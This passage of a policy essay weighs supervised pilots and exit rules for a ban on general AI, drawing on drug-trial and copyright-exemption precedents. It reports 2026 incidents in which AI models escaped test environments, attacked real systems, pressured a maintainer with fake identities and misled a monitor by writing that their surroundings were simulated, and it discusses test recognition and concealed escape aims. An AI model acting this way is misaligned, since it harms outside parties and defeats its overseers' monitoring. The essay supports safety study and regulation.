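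The rate rose across three successive OpenAI models, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, then fell to 1 percent or less for three later models. An authority that piloted GPT-5.5 would have seen a rate of 0 percent and had no warning about Astra.

That clean record was not very reassuring about GPT-5.5 either. The model sometimes prepared attacks without delivering them and, according to its written reasoning, mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. A more capable successor would presumably face fewer of them.

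Versions of what a developer considers one model can also differ. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish, and left these tasks out when training the second. The second did slightly worse on tests of its behavior, but within the variation Anthropic had seen before, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably made the model worse.

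An authority also cannot assume that models behave steadily better or worse as they become more capable. In another analysis, UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity exercises, with no clear trend by capability. It concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The authority could require a new pilot for every model, but it would then need to decide how much change makes a model new. The two versions of Mythos 5 suggest that a small change should be enough.

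### Systems that recognize a test

The polyoma experiments worked partly because a virus cannot behave differently when scientists are watching. An AI system may notice clues that it is in a test and change its behavior. Researchers study whether a model has noticed by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

In the simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. (UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended.) Newer Anthropic models did so much more often and misbehaved much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better aligned or better at recognizing the test. These explanations have opposite implications for an authority deciding whether to trust the newest model.

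A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, while one that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it thinks nobody would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate the danger. In Anthropic's own simulation, the company's newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had described their surroundings as fake.

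Such results still matter, because models also mistake real settings for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models doing real internal work wrote that they were in a simulation 0.76 percent of the time. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean toward this conclusion because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model has written that its situation isn't real.

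Asking the model does not solve the problem, because its answers can give supervisors the wrong impression. The researchers rebuilt the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually agreed that an attack would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications, and in three of 25 runs that also included an explicit instruction not to attack.

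Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that models could not reliably tell from real use. This is encouraging, but evaluators have to repeat the work for each generation of models. UK AISI later found that two newer models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. It said this was not enough to conclude that they never would, partly because they might have recognized the test.

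### Whether a test can be both safe and informative

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that this problem has no solution for some advanced systems. They focus on agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. Suppose a developer trains such an agent to maximize its reward, a score the developer controls. People can withhold the reward, so the agent could get more of it by taking control away from them. It would also have reason to hide this aim until it could succeed.

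A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape human control could itself cause the disaster, because the agent may take that opportunity. If the test offers no such opportunity, a sufficiently capable agent may realize that it cannot escape and behave well, so the developer learns little. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, makes the same point about real and artificial test environments. For these agents, a safe pilot would have a *d* close to zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build them, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to do so.

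People can reasonably dispute several of the argument's premises. It applies to "sufficiently capable" agents, and nobody knows exactly when a system becomes one. Developers might build general AI that does not pursue long-term goals. A simulation might also fool a very capable agent, although the simulation's designers would have trouble proving that it had.

AISI's experience resembles a milder form of the dilemma. The July exercise had a real internet connection and showed serious misbehavior, but it also resulted in attacks on strangers. The later simulations endangered nobody but left the researchers unsure how to interpret the best results.

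Still, a safe test can reveal dangerous behavior in a system that does not hide it. In Anthropic's simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Anthropic built the simulation after the incidents, when it knew what to look for, so the result shows that a safe test was possible, but evaluators might not have thought of it in time.

### The testing incidents of 2026

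On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the exercises incorrectly and left the connection open.

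In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside systems installed, and gained access to a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. A third stopped after identifying its surroundings as real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued, so the good outcome may have been luck.

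AISI's incident had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the actions from succeeding.

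These events affect the case for pilots in three ways. First, supervisors may not notice what happens. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests began on July 25, and its security team detected unusual data transfers on July 28 through general monitoring not designed for the exercise. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. One of Anthropic's incidents dated from January, but the company did not find it until August. A danger that appears during a pilot does not count toward *d* if it is discovered only after the pilot ends.

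Automated supervision can fail too. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reviews records after the event, and it would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The model had reasoned in writing that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50 percent.

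The incidents also show that evaluators can rely on old judgments for too long. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access, is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that explanation in September after a fuller investigation.

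Finally, the pilot itself is a risk. AISI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its products would have blocked the three incidents it examined most closely. A pilot that kept safeguards on would be safer but would show less about what the model does when they fail.

Where AI is legal, testing usually comes before a release that would happen anyway, so it can reduce the total risk. Under a ban, nobody would run the system without the pilot, so the pilot adds risk. If *p* is 10 percent and a dangerous system has a one-in-50 chance of causing a catastrophe during the pilot, the pilot carries a one-in-500 chance of catastrophe. That risk might be worth taking if the pilot has a high *d*, but clearly not if passing it would only lower *p* from 10 percent to 9.5 percent.

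### Small failures before large ones

Supporters of pilots can point to the same incidents. Anthropic calls them "valuable warning shots", and it has a good case, because the evaluators found serious faults while the harm was still limited, told others about them and changed their tests. An authority that had banned running these models would have avoided the attacks but would know less about how such models behave.

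OpenAI's long-running model is perhaps a better example, because the company stopped in time to use what it had learned. After seeing new failures in limited internal use, it suspended access, then built new tests and improved the model's training and monitoring. Developers can use the results of such a pilot to make the system safer, as well as to estimate *p*. Anthropic likewise found that more varied alignment training reduced the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the median score was 4 for the released model and 2 with the extra training.

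Minor failures may also come before serious ones. Anthropic does not regard its incidents as a new kind of misalignment. One of its models had argued itself into price-fixing in an earlier test, despite having described the practice as unethical, and another had recklessly searched for user credentials. If dangerous tendencies usually develop gradually, supervisors should see mild versions before any catastrophe.

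This is also a serious reply to Cohen and colleagues. A system that hides its intentions has to hide them on every task, and its less capable predecessors would have had to as well. Suppose a dangerous system slips once in every thousand tasks and supervisors notice each slip. By the rule of three, they would have a 95 percent chance of catching it within about 3,000 tasks. A pilot could easily include millions of tasks, enough to catch a system that slipped far less often.

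The reply is convincing about careless systems, which may be the kind developers build first. It is less convincing about a system that waits for an opportunity the pilot never offers, because its chance of slipping on each task could be zero, and adding tasks would not help. Supervisors also miss some slips, as when Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the relevant faults but had not expected them to become this severe. Small failures may therefore show an authority which dangers to worry about, but not how soon they will grow.

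### Methods that could raise the chance of detection

Besides observing a system's conduct, an authority can consider a safety case, which could argue that the system lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe or that outside controls would stop it if it tried. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies some of this reasoning to whole companies. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. A pilot of a single product would miss much of this. But METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any of their private information.

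Arguments about ability have their own weaknesses. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated certain behavior by the model. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published account. A safety case based on such a result would need to explain both the evaluators' choices and the company's approval.

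Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because researchers would not have to take its words or conduct at face value. Anthropic's interpretability work on Mythos 5 weakly suggested that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state or overstated its confidence. This is the right kind of evidence, but there is far too little of it to certify a system. Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps overseers catch misbehavior. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released such tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

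An authority could estimate part of *d* by testing a model known to be bad. Anthropic did something like this when it simulated an attack similar to one in OpenAI's incident. None of its eight released models carried out the attack. A model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored did so in 38 percent of runs, so ten runs would have about a 99 percent chance of exposing it. Using a known bad model is a helpful check on the test, but it measures detection only for that kind of model, and this one was not trying to hide.

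Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Severe risks may arise earlier, while employees are using the model. These risks also depend partly on the company's procedures.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or human control. They will study training, tests and internal use, and ask whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with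 OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception.

Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, which will help outsiders judge what a clean result means. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches a similar view, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. An authority enforcing a ban would have more leverage, because it could refuse an exception to any developer that limited the assessors' access.

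Together these methods could plausibly raise *d* a good deal for the models of 2026, but nobody has shown by how much, and they work best on faults evaluators can already describe. If they raised *d* from 0.05 to 0.5, a clean pilot would lower a 10 percent chance of danger to about 5 percent, which is real progress but far from enough to lift a ban.

### Which claims a pilot could support

A pilot could provide good evidence about reliability. Supervisors could count how often the system gives wrong answers or fails to finish a task, and compare its failure rate with that of people doing the same work. These errors are common enough to measure, and a system has no obvious reason to avoid them during the pilot and make them afterwards.

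A supervised pilot could also show the authority how often users ask for help with crimes and how often the safeguards refuse. Carefully selected users would probably behave better than the public, so the pilot should include some ordinary users as well as experts paid to attack the safeguards. Even then, the authority would learn little about the risk from a rare user who could kill a great many people.

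A pilot could show whether a particular fix had worked for a known type of failure. Anthropic's tests of whether models try to escape a restricted environment are a good example to follow. The share of runs with an attempt fell from 59 percent for Mythos 5 to zero for Mythos 5.1. That result supports a claim about one model under the tested conditions, though, as with other such tests, the newer model may have recognized that it was being tested.

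A pilot without incidents could not show that the system would remain safe with far more users and access, that it would behave the same way given a real chance to escape control, or that its successor would be safe. A legislature would want to know all three before lifting a ban on general AI. Extending the pilot by a year would add little, because none of these gaps comes from a lack of time. The authority might reasonably allow a somewhat larger trial of the same model, but a danger that appears only at the larger scale could not be seen until that trial was under way.

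## Graduation criteria and default rules set in advance

Suppose a developer finishes a year-long pilot of general AI and asks to run a larger one. If nobody defined success beforehand, the developer and supporters of the ban can each argue from whichever results favor their side. A legislature can prevent some of this by setting a graduation criterion when it writes the exception. This is a test that the exception must pass before the authority widens it or makes it general. The legislature can also set a default rule, which determines what happens if the authority does nothing by a deadline.

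### Why the test should come before the results

Imagine that an authority has five tests. A safe system passes each of them 90 percent of the time, and a dangerous system passes each 20 percent of the time. If the authority names one test in advance, a dangerous system gets through one time in five. If the developer can choose afterwards which test should count, a dangerous system passes at least one about 67 percent of the time. If opponents can choose, a safe system fails at least one about 41 percent of the time. (These figures assume that the five results are independent.)

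This can happen even when both sides are honest, because after a trial there is nearly always a decent reason to discount an awkward result, for example that the users were unusual or that engineers have since fixed the fault.

An authority that commits to criteria early will sometimes need to change them, because it knows least about the technology when it writes the first one. A reasonable compromise is to let it change the criteria for stages that have not begun, but not the criteria for judging results that somebody has already seen. If officials discover a new danger halfway through a stage, they should be able to stop the trial without claiming that the developer failed the original test.

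### What a criterion has to settle

A rule that allows expansion if a pilot "raises no serious concerns" postpones the argument over what counts as serious until after the pilot. A usable criterion names a measure, such as the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, and a threshold, such as 95 percent. It also specifies how many requests the testers make, what kind they are, and who writes them.

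Sample size matters as much as the threshold. A system with a true refusal rate of 92 percent on harmful requests has about an 18 percent chance of scoring 95 percent or better on a test of 100 requests. On a test of 1,000, its chance is well below one in a thousand. California's mileage thresholds for driverless cars specify how far a company must test but set no maximum number of failures, so the company doesn't know how well its cars must perform.

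Someone also has to judge the result, preferably someone with no stake in the outcome. The doctors who reviewed Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah worked for Doctronic. They may have been fair, but an outsider has no way to tell.

The criterion needs a deadline for the decision and a list of grounds for revoking the permission regardless of the score. Hiding an incident should be one ground. Another should be evidence of serious danger, even if the developer has kept every promise. The SANDBOX Act does not clearly include this second ground.

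### What happens if nobody decides

A deadline can pass when an existing exception expires or while an application is waiting for an answer. The table shows the usual defaults.

| Default | Error it invites | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| At expiry, the exception lapses | A useful and harmless activity stops | Supporters of the ban and rivals of the holder |
| At expiry, the exception renews | A harmful or pointless exception continues | The holder |
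| At expiry, the exception becomes a general rule | The ban ends without anyone judging the evidence | Firms waiting to enter, and holders who want to expand |
| On silence, refusal | Safe projects never start | Supporters of the ban and developers already admitted |
| On silence, deemed approval | A dangerous project starts unexamined | Applicants, especially those whose files are hard to review |

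A default rule gives anyone who gains from delay a reason to cause it. Under deemed approval, where silence counts as approval, an applicant can submit 10,000 pages the week before a holiday so that reviewers miss the deadline. A government that dislikes the ban can leave the reviewers' posts empty, so that applications are approved without review. If silence means refusal, leaving those posts empty makes the ban stricter. The draft superintelligence treaty's 30-day approval comes close to refusal by silence because the agency can postpone it without limit.

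Automatic conversion gives a holder mixed motives. The holder would no longer have to ask for renewals, but it would lose its head start because every competitor could enter at the same time.

Which error is worse depends on the size of the harm. Let *q* be the chance that an unexamined application is dangerous, *H* the harm if it is, and *B* what society loses when a safe project has to wait. Approving by default is the smaller mistake if:

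*qH* < (1 − *q*)*B*

If *q* is 2 percent, deemed approval is better unless the harm would be more than 49 times the loss from waiting. The harm may well be below that threshold for a drone flight over an empty field, partly because the regulator can cancel the permission after the first accident, which limits *H*. But if the harm were a hundred million times the loss from waiting, *q* would have to be below about one in a hundred million for deemed approval to be better, and no authority could know that about an application it had not read.

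Waiting also causes harm. If general AI would speed up medical research, people will die of diseases that it might have helped to cure. But if the authority wrongly refuses a safe project, the developer can apply again, and the losses from the delay stop growing once the authority corrects its mistake. Revoking a permit after a catastrophe would not undo the damage.

This argument supports refusal as the default for new or wider permissions, but it doesn't quite settle what should happen when an existing permission expires. If hospitals already depended on a system, switching it off abruptly could kill patients, so an expiry rule needs some way to wind the system down.

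### Copyright exemptions that expire every three years

American copyright law has a long record of exceptions that lapse by default. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, even to do something legal with the contents. These locks now cover the copyrighted software in tractors and medical devices as well as films and e-books, so a farmer who bypasses one to repair a tractor can break copyright law.

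Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. These exemptions are carve-outs, because anyone in the described group can rely on them without applying. Each exemption ends after three years unless the Librarian adopts it again.

Until the 2018 round, supporters of an exemption had to prove their case again each time, even if nobody disagreed. *Statement of Regan A. Smith* (Smith 2020), Senate testimony by the Copyright Office's general counsel, gives the example of software that reads e-books aloud to blind people. In 2015 the American Foundation for the Blind took part in three rounds of comments and sent two people to a hearing to defend an exemption that nobody opposed, while in 2018 it only had to write four paragraphs.

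The U.S. Copyright Office reuses old evidence when deciding whether to renew an exemption. Under its *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), a petitioner explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption and swears that the facts and law behind it have not materially changed. An opponent must then produce evidence of new developments, such as a court ruling or a new business model, rather than speculate. If the opponent succeeds, the exemption goes through the full procedure as if it were new.

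Section 1201 exemptions now rarely disappear. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended renewing all of them in 2018 and 2021, according to its *Final Rule Published in Eighth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2021). In 2024 it recommended renewing every exemption for which someone had filed a petition. In October 2026 it proposed readopting all but one in the coming round, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The remaining exemption, for repairing medical devices, met meaningful opposition and will get a full review. Device manufacturers had already opposed it in 2024, according to a campaigner quoted in TechNation.

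The number of exemptions has also grown. The Librarian adopted two in 2000, and by 2018 they covered 14 types of use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists 27, of which 26 should continue without a full review. These counts are only roughly comparable because the office has not always divided the exemptions in the same way. New requests are still not approved automatically. In 2024 the office grouped them into seven classes and recommended granting at least part of what was requested in three, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

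The only exemption that lapsed in 2024 had let people with physical disabilities play video games with alternative controllers or software. According to a footnote to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), nobody asked to renew it. No official had found that disabled players no longer needed it. When exemptions expire by default, people can lose one they still need, and this group may not have had a lawyer tracking the deadline.

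Easy renewal can also produce the opposite error. One exemption lets authors put film clips in multimedia e-books. In 2018 and 2021 its supporters filed very similar petitions, which reported that one professor was still working on an e-book series. They cited her work again in the round that ended in 2024. The office renewed the exemption, but suggested that next time they describe her progress or point to other people who rely on it. Other authors may use it, but the renewal form does not require anyone to count them or report whether the exemption has led to piracy.

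A renewal procedure that assumes nothing has changed is acceptable for film clips, because infringing copying remains illegal even if the copier had permission to bypass the lock, so a court can still deal with the main harm. The same procedure would be reckless for an AI system that its developer updates every few months.

None of the temporary exemptions seems to have become a permanent exception. The Copyright Office's 2026 notice cites the same seven subsections of permanent exceptions that Smith listed in 2020. Phone unlocking, which lets an owner move a phone to another network, came closest. The Librarian exempted it in 2006, renewed the exemption in 2010 and narrowed it in 2012. In 2014 Congress passed the statute reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act*, which restored the 2010 wording but left the three-year cycle in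 place. Its one lasting change was to let owners have someone else unlock their phones for them.

In 2017 the Copyright Office asked Congress to consider permanent exemptions for unlocking, repair and technology that helps blind readers. Lawmakers have since introduced bills on repairing mobility devices (Ritti, 2025, *US legislation would exempt mobility device repair from DMCA liability*) and farm equipment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Farm Freedom to Repair Act*). But in late 2026 the office was still handling repair through temporary exemptions.

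Trade agreements may be part of the reason. Band, a copyright lawyer, concluded that they appeared to rule out a permanent solution for phone unlocking. Easy renewal may also contribute, because a group that can keep its exemption by filing a short form every three years has less reason to spend money lobbying Congress. Similarly, a firm with a waiver has less reason to campaign against the ban.

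### Drug trials that start after 30 days

In the United States, a company can start a drug trial if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't object, but it can't sell the drug without the agency's explicit approval. Under the rules in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (2026), a company that wants to give people an unapproved drug sends the FDA its plan. The company may begin the trial 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend the trial.

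The FDA's drug center received 1,960 of these applications in 2025, nearly eight per working day, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. Most go ahead, but reviewers do object to some. In fiscal year 2013, the center put 125 of 1,410 new applications, about 9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those trials were active within a year, which suggests that a hold is often a demand for corrections.

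This default is tolerable because a first trial is small. It generally involves 20 to 80 closely monitored people, who have normally consented. A second phase usually includes no more than several hundred patients, and a third up to several thousand. If the drug is harmful, doctors stop giving it, and the harm does not spread to people who never took it.

The FDA also needs to be able to stop a trial quickly. Some companies wanted most holds to take effect only after they had exhausted their appeals. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its procedures must fit the short time reviewers have to decide. If the agency finds an immediate and substantial danger, it must end the trial at once and offer a hearing afterwards.

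When the danger is greater, an agency's silence no longer counts as permission. Once the FDA has put a trial on hold and the company has sent a complete response, the agency has 30 days to answer, but the trial stays stopped if it misses that deadline. A trial that would treat patients without their consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious, also cannot begin without written authorization. An AI system that could harm the public resembles a trial without consent more than an ordinary drug trial, since most of the people at risk would never have agreed to take part.

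The rules also let a company and the FDA fix a criterion in advance. Before the expensive third phase, the company can meet FDA officials and agree on the design of its studies, and the agency records the agreement in minutes. Unless a significant scientific development occurs, officials must then presume that studies done as agreed are adequately designed for marketing approval. The company still has to get good results, but the FDA can't easily decide afterwards that a different study was needed.

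Even after successful trials, a company needs separate approval for each drug it wants to sell. Preliminary FDA figures show that the agency approved 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard ones from fiscal 2024 in the first round of review, so companies that have finished their trials and consider their evidence sufficient still quite often have to try again. During the trials they may not sell the drug commercially, and if the FDA lets them charge patients, they can generally recover only their direct costs. They also may not unduly prolong a trial once they have enough data to apply. These limits give a company a strong reason to seek a final decision, which a developer earning full commercial revenue from a pilot would not have.

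Regulators face pressure to move faster even when the default is 30 days. In September 2026 the FDA started a pilot to speed up first trials in humans. According to RAPS's *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*, companies work with qualified research institutions and submit their material in parts, which presumably lets reviewers start before the file is complete.

### Experiments written into law

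In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás studies experimental laws. Such a law departs from existing rules for a limited time, usually for a limited group or area, and somebody evaluates it before the legislature decides what to do next. The telemedicine exception did not meet this definition for most of the time it was in force, because nobody had a duty to evaluate it.

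Experimental laws raise a problem of equal treatment because similar firms operate under different rules during the trial. Legislatures can defend this if they choose participants by objective criteria and need the comparison to make a better law for everyone. The defense gets weaker with every renewal. Once a trial stops producing useful information, its participants have a privilege that rejected rivals can fairly complain about. A cap on renewals therefore protects competitors as well as the public.

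Some German statutes contain experimentation clauses. The one in the Passenger Transport Act lets authorities approve new kinds of transport case by case for a few years. Shared minibuses booked through an app started under this clause, and in 2021 parliament gave such services permanent categories of their own. The clause's time limit helped, because the authorities could not keep extending it.

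In 2024 the German cabinet approved a broader sandbox bill, but parliament had not passed it before the early election of 2025. The bill would have set common standards for trials and created a central office to share their lessons. Collecting lessons in one place is sensible, as the FAA's missing records on night flights show. But an evaluation duty should also require the legislature to respond, which Utah's does not.

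### An illustrative exit rule for a ban on general AI

The following rule is an illustration that no legislature has considered. It assumes that an authority already enforces a ban on general AI and that the law allows supervised exceptions. The user numbers and time limits are guesses. A developer would need an approved safety case before training anything.

| Stage | What the developer may do | Condition for going further |
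|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Train and run the system with no outside users or connections | Supervisors catch all of 300 planted faults and raise false alarms in at most 1 percent of normal runs |
| Limited | Serve up to 1,000 users through monitored connections | The same test with new faults, and no unreported serious incident |
| Wide | Serve up to 100,000 users | No wider individual permit; the authority must consider a general rule |

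The planted faults test whether the supervisors notice when the system misbehaves. In some runs, an outside judge secretly replaces the system with a version trained to misbehave. If the supervisors catch 300 out of 300, the rule of three suggests that they miss fewer than 1 percent of faults of that kind. Without the limit on false alarms, supervisors could pass by flagging everything.

A testing body would act as the judge. Its members would serve fixed terms, and neither the authority nor a developer could dismiss them for an unwelcome result. All applicants would pay for the body through a levy that did not depend on the outcome. It would publish every result, including failed attempts, within 30 days. It could withhold details that would help an attacker, but would have to state what kind of information it had withheld and why.

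Any developer that met the published conditions could enter. If qualified applicants outnumbered places, the authority would hold a lottery, which would treat them equally and make the results more representative than those of hand-picked firms.

Each permit would last 12 months, and the authority could renew it once at the same stage. After that, the developer would have to advance, go back a stage or stop. A newly trained version would start again at the sealed stage. This would seriously burden companies that replace their models every few months, and users would often have an older system than the developer could offer. But without this rule, the authority would be releasing a model it hadn't tested.

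The defaults would differ according to what the authority was deciding:

- To widen a permission, the judge would have to certify the result and the authority would have to approve it in a recorded vote. Silence would mean refusal. If the authority missed a 90-day deadline, a court could order it to decide, but could not order it to approve.
- To withdraw a permission, either the judge or the authority could act alone, with immediate effect. The suspension would last until both agreed in writing to lift it.
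- At expiry, the developer could take no new users. Existing users would have 60 days to switch to something else, unless the system was dangerous. The developer would then surrender every copy for sealed storage or destruction.

After three developers had completed the wide stage, the authority would have a year to propose a general rule or publish its reasons for keeping individual permits. The legislature would then have to vote on the authority's choice, so nothing would convert automatically. The legislature might well choose permanent licensing, as it has for medicines.

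### Gaming the measure

A developer allowed to repeat a test until it passes will eventually pass by luck. If a team of supervisors catches 99 percent of planted faults on average, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test that requires it to catch all 300 faults. With ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40 percent.

Allowing only one attempt, however, would be harsh on good teams. A team that catches 99.9 percent of the faults would still miss at least one fault in about a quarter of tests. With two attempts, it would pass 93 percent of the time, and the weaker team about 10 percent of the time. Two attempts therefore seem a fair limit, although passing on the second is weaker evidence than passing on the first.

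Developers could also learn what the judge's planted faults look like. If the judge always used models that stole passwords, supervisors would build a detector specialized for password theft. The judge would have to keep inventing new faults and stop its staff from leaving to work for companies they had just tested. Even so, a company with a thousand engineers would have an advantage over a testing body with 50, and the test would probably get easier over time unless somebody made it harder.

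### Risks that nobody can measure

The judge can plant only the faults it can imagine and build. A perfect score, like any other clean pilot, would therefore not rule out problems such as systems that hide better or dangers that appear only with millions of users, even if the judge planted 3,000 faults instead of 300.

The rule could require the judge to list, next to each result, the dangers that the test did not cover. Legislators would then have to decide whether to accept those risks, and could not present that choice as a technical finding. They might reasonably decide that no developer should go beyond the sealed stage. They could also exclude some systems, such as the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues think nobody should build.

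Supporters of a ban may object that a list of stages leads people to expect that someone will reach the last one. Companies would invest on that assumption and then complain that a refusal had ruined them. This objection is strong, and the statute could answer only part of it by declaring that passing one stage creates no right to the next. Investors have ignored official end dates before, usually because officials gave them reason to.

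### Political override

A legislature can repeal any criterion that an earlier legislature wrote. Congress similarly replaced the Librarian of Congress's 2012 decision on phone unlocking with wording it preferred. Most phone owners presumably welcomed the change, and elected representatives should be able to overrule experts. But they could also allow a general AI system that had failed its test, perhaps because a rival country had announced a better system.

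A government may not need a new law to get around the criteria. It could appoint a friendly judge when a term ended, leave the testing body understaffed or declare that a system was not general AI. A rule that treats silence as refusal gives some protection against neglect, because an understaffed authority could not widen what is permitted, but it gives none against officials who are eager to grant approval.

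Fixed terms, a levy outside the annual budget and published results would make an override slower and easier to see. The statute could also require the government to publish the judge's report at least 30 days before any vote to set it aside. Members of parliament could still release a system that had failed, but they would have to vote for it by name after the public had had time to read why it failed.
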